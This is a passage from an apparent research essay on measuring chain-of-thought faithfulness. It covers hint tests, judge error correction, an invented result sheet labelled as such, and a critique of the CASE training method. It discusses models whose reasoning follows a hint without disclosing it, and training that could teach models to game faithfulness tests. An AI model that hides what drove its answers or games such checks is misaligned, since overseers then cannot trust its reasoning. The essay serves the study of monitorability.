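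The researcher also has to decide how to interpret the results before seeing them. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, the step-removal score ranked only 35% of pairs correctly. Someone who chose the score's direction afterwards could have presented the same data as a detector that was right 65% of the time. The study reports both figures and labels the 65% figure as inverted. It also named two of its transfer tests in advance as the decisive ones and corrected for having run two, which raised the p-value for Llama from 0.017 to 0.034.

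If two tests of dependence give opposite results, a good rule also leaves the claim undecided until the researcher finds out why.

### Reporting the results

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* proposes that researchers who run hint tests publish their exact classification method, including the full prompt for any judge model. They should apply at least two classifiers to the same texts and report a range of rates instead of a single one. They should also be cautious about comparing papers that used different classifiers.

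The paper's results show why an ordinary confidence interval is not enough. The 95% interval is 68.8% to 70.6% for the strict judge and 81.9% to 83.3% for the more lenient pipeline. Both intervals are less than two points wide, but they are more than 11 points apart. Collecting more texts would narrow the intervals but not close the gap.

The true rate can also lie outside the range if all the judges make similar mistakes. A sample of human labels allows a correction. Suppose a judge finds a share q of the real acknowledgements and wrongly reports one in a share f of the other texts. If its observed rate is o, the corrected rate is

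t = (o − f) / (q − f).

With q = 0.80, f = 0.05 and o = 0.30, the corrected rate is 0.33. The correction only works well if the judge is reasonably accurate. For the weak judge that Zaman and Srivastava used, q was 0.31 and f was about 0.11, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by about five points.

### An invented result sheet

The following figures are invented. They describe an imaginary model on algebra problems that it cannot solve without writing. Before running the tests, the researchers adopt this rule:

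- The dependence claim holds if, on both tests, answers change at least 30 percentage points more often than after a harmless edit. The lower end of the 95% interval for the difference must meet this standard.
- The disclosure claim holds if, on both tests, the strict judge's whole interval is above 80%. It fails if the lenient judge's whole interval is below 80% on both.
- In all other cases, the claim is undecided.
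- CC-SHAP supports no claim, because it has neither a second test nor a control.

| Test | Invented result | 95% interval | Range over prompts or judges | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Mistakes: answer changed | 78% of 400 | 74% to 82% | 73% to 81%, three prompts | 9% changed after a harmless rewording |
| Swapped reasoning: answer followed it | 71% of 400 | 67% to 75% | 66% to 74%, three prompts | 8% changed after a swap with the same conclusion |
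| Hint test: opinion disclosed | 22% of 200 | 16% to 28% | 22% to 41%, two judges | Both judges found 95% of planted mentions |
| Changed detail: influence disclosed | 18% of 120 | 11% to 25% | 18% to 29%, two judges | Both judges found 93% of planted mentions |
| CC-SHAP | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.09, three prompts | None |

For the swapped-reasoning test, the researchers change one number in a problem and have the model write its reasoning for the changed problem. They then remove the last sentence of that reasoning, so that the model can't copy a stated answer, and place the rest under the original problem. For the changed-detail test, they alter something irrelevant, such as the name of the person asking, and keep the cases where the answer changes.

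The sheet supports the claim that the model's answers to such problems usually depend on its written steps. Answers changed 69 percentage points more often after a mistake than after a rewording, with an interval of about 64 to 74 points if we treat the two rates as independent. For swapped reasoning, the difference is 63 points (about 58 to 68). The sheet does not show that every answer depends on the reasoning, since 22% stayed the same after a planted mistake. The model may have corrected some of those mistakes and ignored others.

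The disclosure claim fails because, even with the lenient judge, the upper end of the interval is 48% for the hint test and 37% for changed details. Some switches would have happened without the hint, but these would have to make up more than half of the cases to explain a rate this low. A reader could reasonably use the written steps to locate an error in the model's algebra, but could not rely on them to find out whether a user's opinion had influenced the answer.

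The results on the sheet don't support a broader claim that the reasoning is faithful or that it is unfaithful. They also don't show whether the opinions affected the answer directly or through the reasoning. To find out, the researchers would need mediation analysis on the cases where the opinion changed the answer. The CC-SHAP score of 0.05 doesn't affect these conclusions, and neither would a score of 0.15.

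### Objections to a battery

More tests give a developer more results to choose from. If a model lacks a property but has a 5% chance of passing each of six independent tests anyway, it has a 26% chance of passing at least one. Publishing the rule and all the results removes this advantage, but a developer could still run the whole battery on many versions, or with many sets of questions, and publish only the best run. Preventing that would require an outside evaluator or a public record of every run.

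Another objection is that passing every test may be impossible, since passing both Filler Tokens and FUR nearly is. A battery does not have to require passing both, because it ties each test to a particular claim.

A critic could also argue that passing proves little. How much it proves depends on the tests' error rates and on whether they make the same errors. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of depending on its reasoning, and a test passes 90% of models that do and 30% of those that don't. One pass raises the probability to 75%. A pass on a second test with the same rates and independent errors raises it to 90%, but if the second test always makes the same mistakes as the first, it stays at 75%. Nobody has measured these rates for the existing tests on chains of thought in general, so we don't yet know how strongly a pass supports a claim. This seems to us the most serious objection, and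 only better controls can answer it.

Tests in a battery can share flaws. Automatic signals tend to detect wrong answers, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* also found that text length can make a signal look useful. Counting the steps without support from earlier steps seemed to work on correct answers, but longer texts have more steps that can lack support, and the share of unsupported steps did no better than chance. A battery should therefore report right and wrong answers separately and check whether text length alone gives the same result.

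The same study offers some hope that tests using different information can complement each other. On Llama's wrong answers, scores from a judge that read the text were almost unrelated to scores from a probe of the model's internal activity (rank correlation 0.05). Combining the two detected unfaithful reasoning modestly but significantly better than the judge alone. The comparison covers only 144 texts from one model, so it needs repeating.

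Some of the most useful additions to the battery are cheap. The strict judge in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* cost $48.99 for 10,276 texts, or about half a cent each. CC-SHAP and FUR take far longer to run than the other tests, but the largest expense is probably human work, such as labelling texts and building control models. Researchers could reuse many of the controls, but they would have to check the judges again whenever a new model writes in a different style.

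### When the tests become a training target

Developers may also train models to do better on a battery. Bean and colleagues warn that a widely used benchmark loses value even when everyone acts in good faith, because researchers keep the methods that happen to suit it. Training directly for the tests would speed up this loss.

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters so that the question would affect the answer only through the reasoning. Their method combines a training stage with a change to how the model answers. They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared measures based on sparse autoencoders.

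For the training stage, they used four kinds of example:

- The ordinary examples contain a question, correct reasoning and the right answer. The model learns to write both the reasoning and the answer.
- The counterfactual examples keep the question but contain reasoning for a wrong answer. The model learns to give that wrong answer.
- The biased examples add a line in which an MIT professor supports a wrong option. The reasoning is still correct, and the model learns to keep the right answer.
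- The empty examples leave out the question, so the model learns to answer from the reasoning and any answer options.

In all but the ordinary examples, they trained the model only on the answer, so that it would not learn to write faulty reasoning. When the trained model answers, a mask keeps the answer tokens from attending directly to the question. On multiple-choice tasks, the mask leaves the options visible. On true-or-false tasks, it hides only 80% of the question, because the model has to know which statement to judge.

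They evaluated the models with Filler Tokens, Early Answering and two further tests. The controlled indirect effect (CIE) is the share of answers that change when counterfactual reasoning replaces the original. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the share that change when the question changes but the reasoning stays the same, so a lower value is better. They combined the four into a geometric mean:

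G = [FT × EA × CIE × (1 − CDE)]^¼.

Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, G was 37% higher than for the strongest competing method in each combination. The gain for Qwen3-8B was 8% on logic questions and 66% on ARC Challenge. Average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 70.3% for the original models. The main results have no confidence intervals.

All four scores improved on the original model's in eight of the 12 combinations. In another, three improved and CIE stayed the same. In the remaining three, one score got worse. This looks like broad agreement, but a more detailed experiment on StrategyQA with Llama-3.1-8B shows that the scores can move in opposite directions:

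| Version of the model | Filler Tokens | Early Answering | CIE | CDE (lower is better) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.324 | 0.612 | 0.382 | 0.543 |
| Trained, no mask | 0.326 | 0.222 | 0.992 | 0.226 | 0.486 |
| Trained, half the question hidden | 0.852 | 0.496 | 0.918 | 0.294 | 0.723 |
| Trained, 80% hidden | 0.930 | 0.679 | 0.834 | 0.480 | 0.723 |
| Trained, all hidden | 0.950 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.654 |

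Training without the mask improved CIE and CDE but made Filler Tokens and Early Answering worse. Hiding more of the question had the reverse effect. G is the same whether 50% or 80% of the question is hidden, although all four scores differ. Wang and colleagues chose 80% partly because accuracy was highest there. The scores at 80% are identical to those in their main results, so they seem to have chosen this setting using the same questions as in the final evaluation.

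FRODO, an earlier method that uses separate models for reasoning and answering, also improved on the same two tests and got worse on the other two. On the same task and with the same base model, its CIE improved to 0.994 and its CDE to 0.050, while its Filler Tokens score fell to 0.382 and its Early Answering score to 0.185. A researcher could have called either method a clear success or a clear failure by choosing which two of the four tests to report.

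None of the four tests is independent of what the method enforces. The counterfactual examples train almost exactly the response that CIE measures, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the counterfactual reasoning for both the training examples and the test. The biased and empty examples train the model to keep its answer when the question changes, which is what CDE measures.

The mask has an even more direct effect on Filler Tokens. If the question is hidden and dots replace the reasoning, the model has little besides the answer options to base its answer on. A random guess among four options would differ from the original answer about 75% of the time. On ARC-Easy with Llama, the mask alone raised the score from 0.042 to 0.610, while training alone raised it to 0.078. The mask does make the answer rely more on what comes after the question, but the model could still choose its answer before writing the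 reasoning, justify it there and then copy it.

The mask also lets information about the question reach the answer indirectly, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. While the model processes its reasoning, it stores information about the question in its internal states, and it can use those states when it answers. This may explain the last row of the table, where changing the question still changed 65% of the answers with the whole question hidden, compared with the 50% expected if the answers were unrelated coin tosses.

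One of their comparisons is close to a control with a known correct result. They deleted the question entirely before the model answered, so the answer could depend only on the visible reasoning and the options. A test of reliance on the written text should rate this version at least as highly as the masked one. On ARC-Easy, however, G was 0.374 for this version and 0.646 for the masked one. CDE was 0.202 for this version, although changing a deleted question should have almost no effect. Either the tests failed on this case or the question was still visible in part of the procedure. If the researchers had planned this comparison as a control, they would have had to find out which.

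They did test the models on new datasets. Across six combinations of model and dataset, G averaged 0.650, compared with 0.366 for the original models. This is good evidence that the effect carries over to other questions, but not that it carries over to other measures of faithfulness, because they used the same four tests. Their evaluation included no hint test, CC-SHAP, FUR or human labels of faithfulness.

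A hint test would have been a particularly useful outside check. The method trains a model to ignore a professor's wrong suggestion when its reasoning is already correct, but not to mention a suggestion that influenced its reasoning. A model whose reasoning followed the professor's suggestion without mentioning it could therefore do well on all four tests.

Training on hint tests would create the opposite problem. Zaman and Srivastava warn that it could teach models to mention artificial hints without making their reasoning more accurate. They cite earlier work that trained models to admit when they were exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The test cases in that work closely resembled the training cases, so it is unclear how far the training generalises. A developer who trains on a battery should therefore reserve at least one test of each construct, and not use it for training or for choosing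 between model versions. The reserved tests should use different methods from the tests used in training, since new questions for the same test would not reveal this kind of overfitting.

### Use in practice

It is unclear whether any laboratory or outside evaluator had adopted a battery like this by late 2026. OpenAI's monitorability suite also combines several kinds of evaluation, but none of them edits the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. Anthropic's system cards have discussed hint tests, which check whether the reasoning discloses a hint's influence but not whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The four indicators proposed in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* would be closer, but the proposal doesn't show that anyone uses them.
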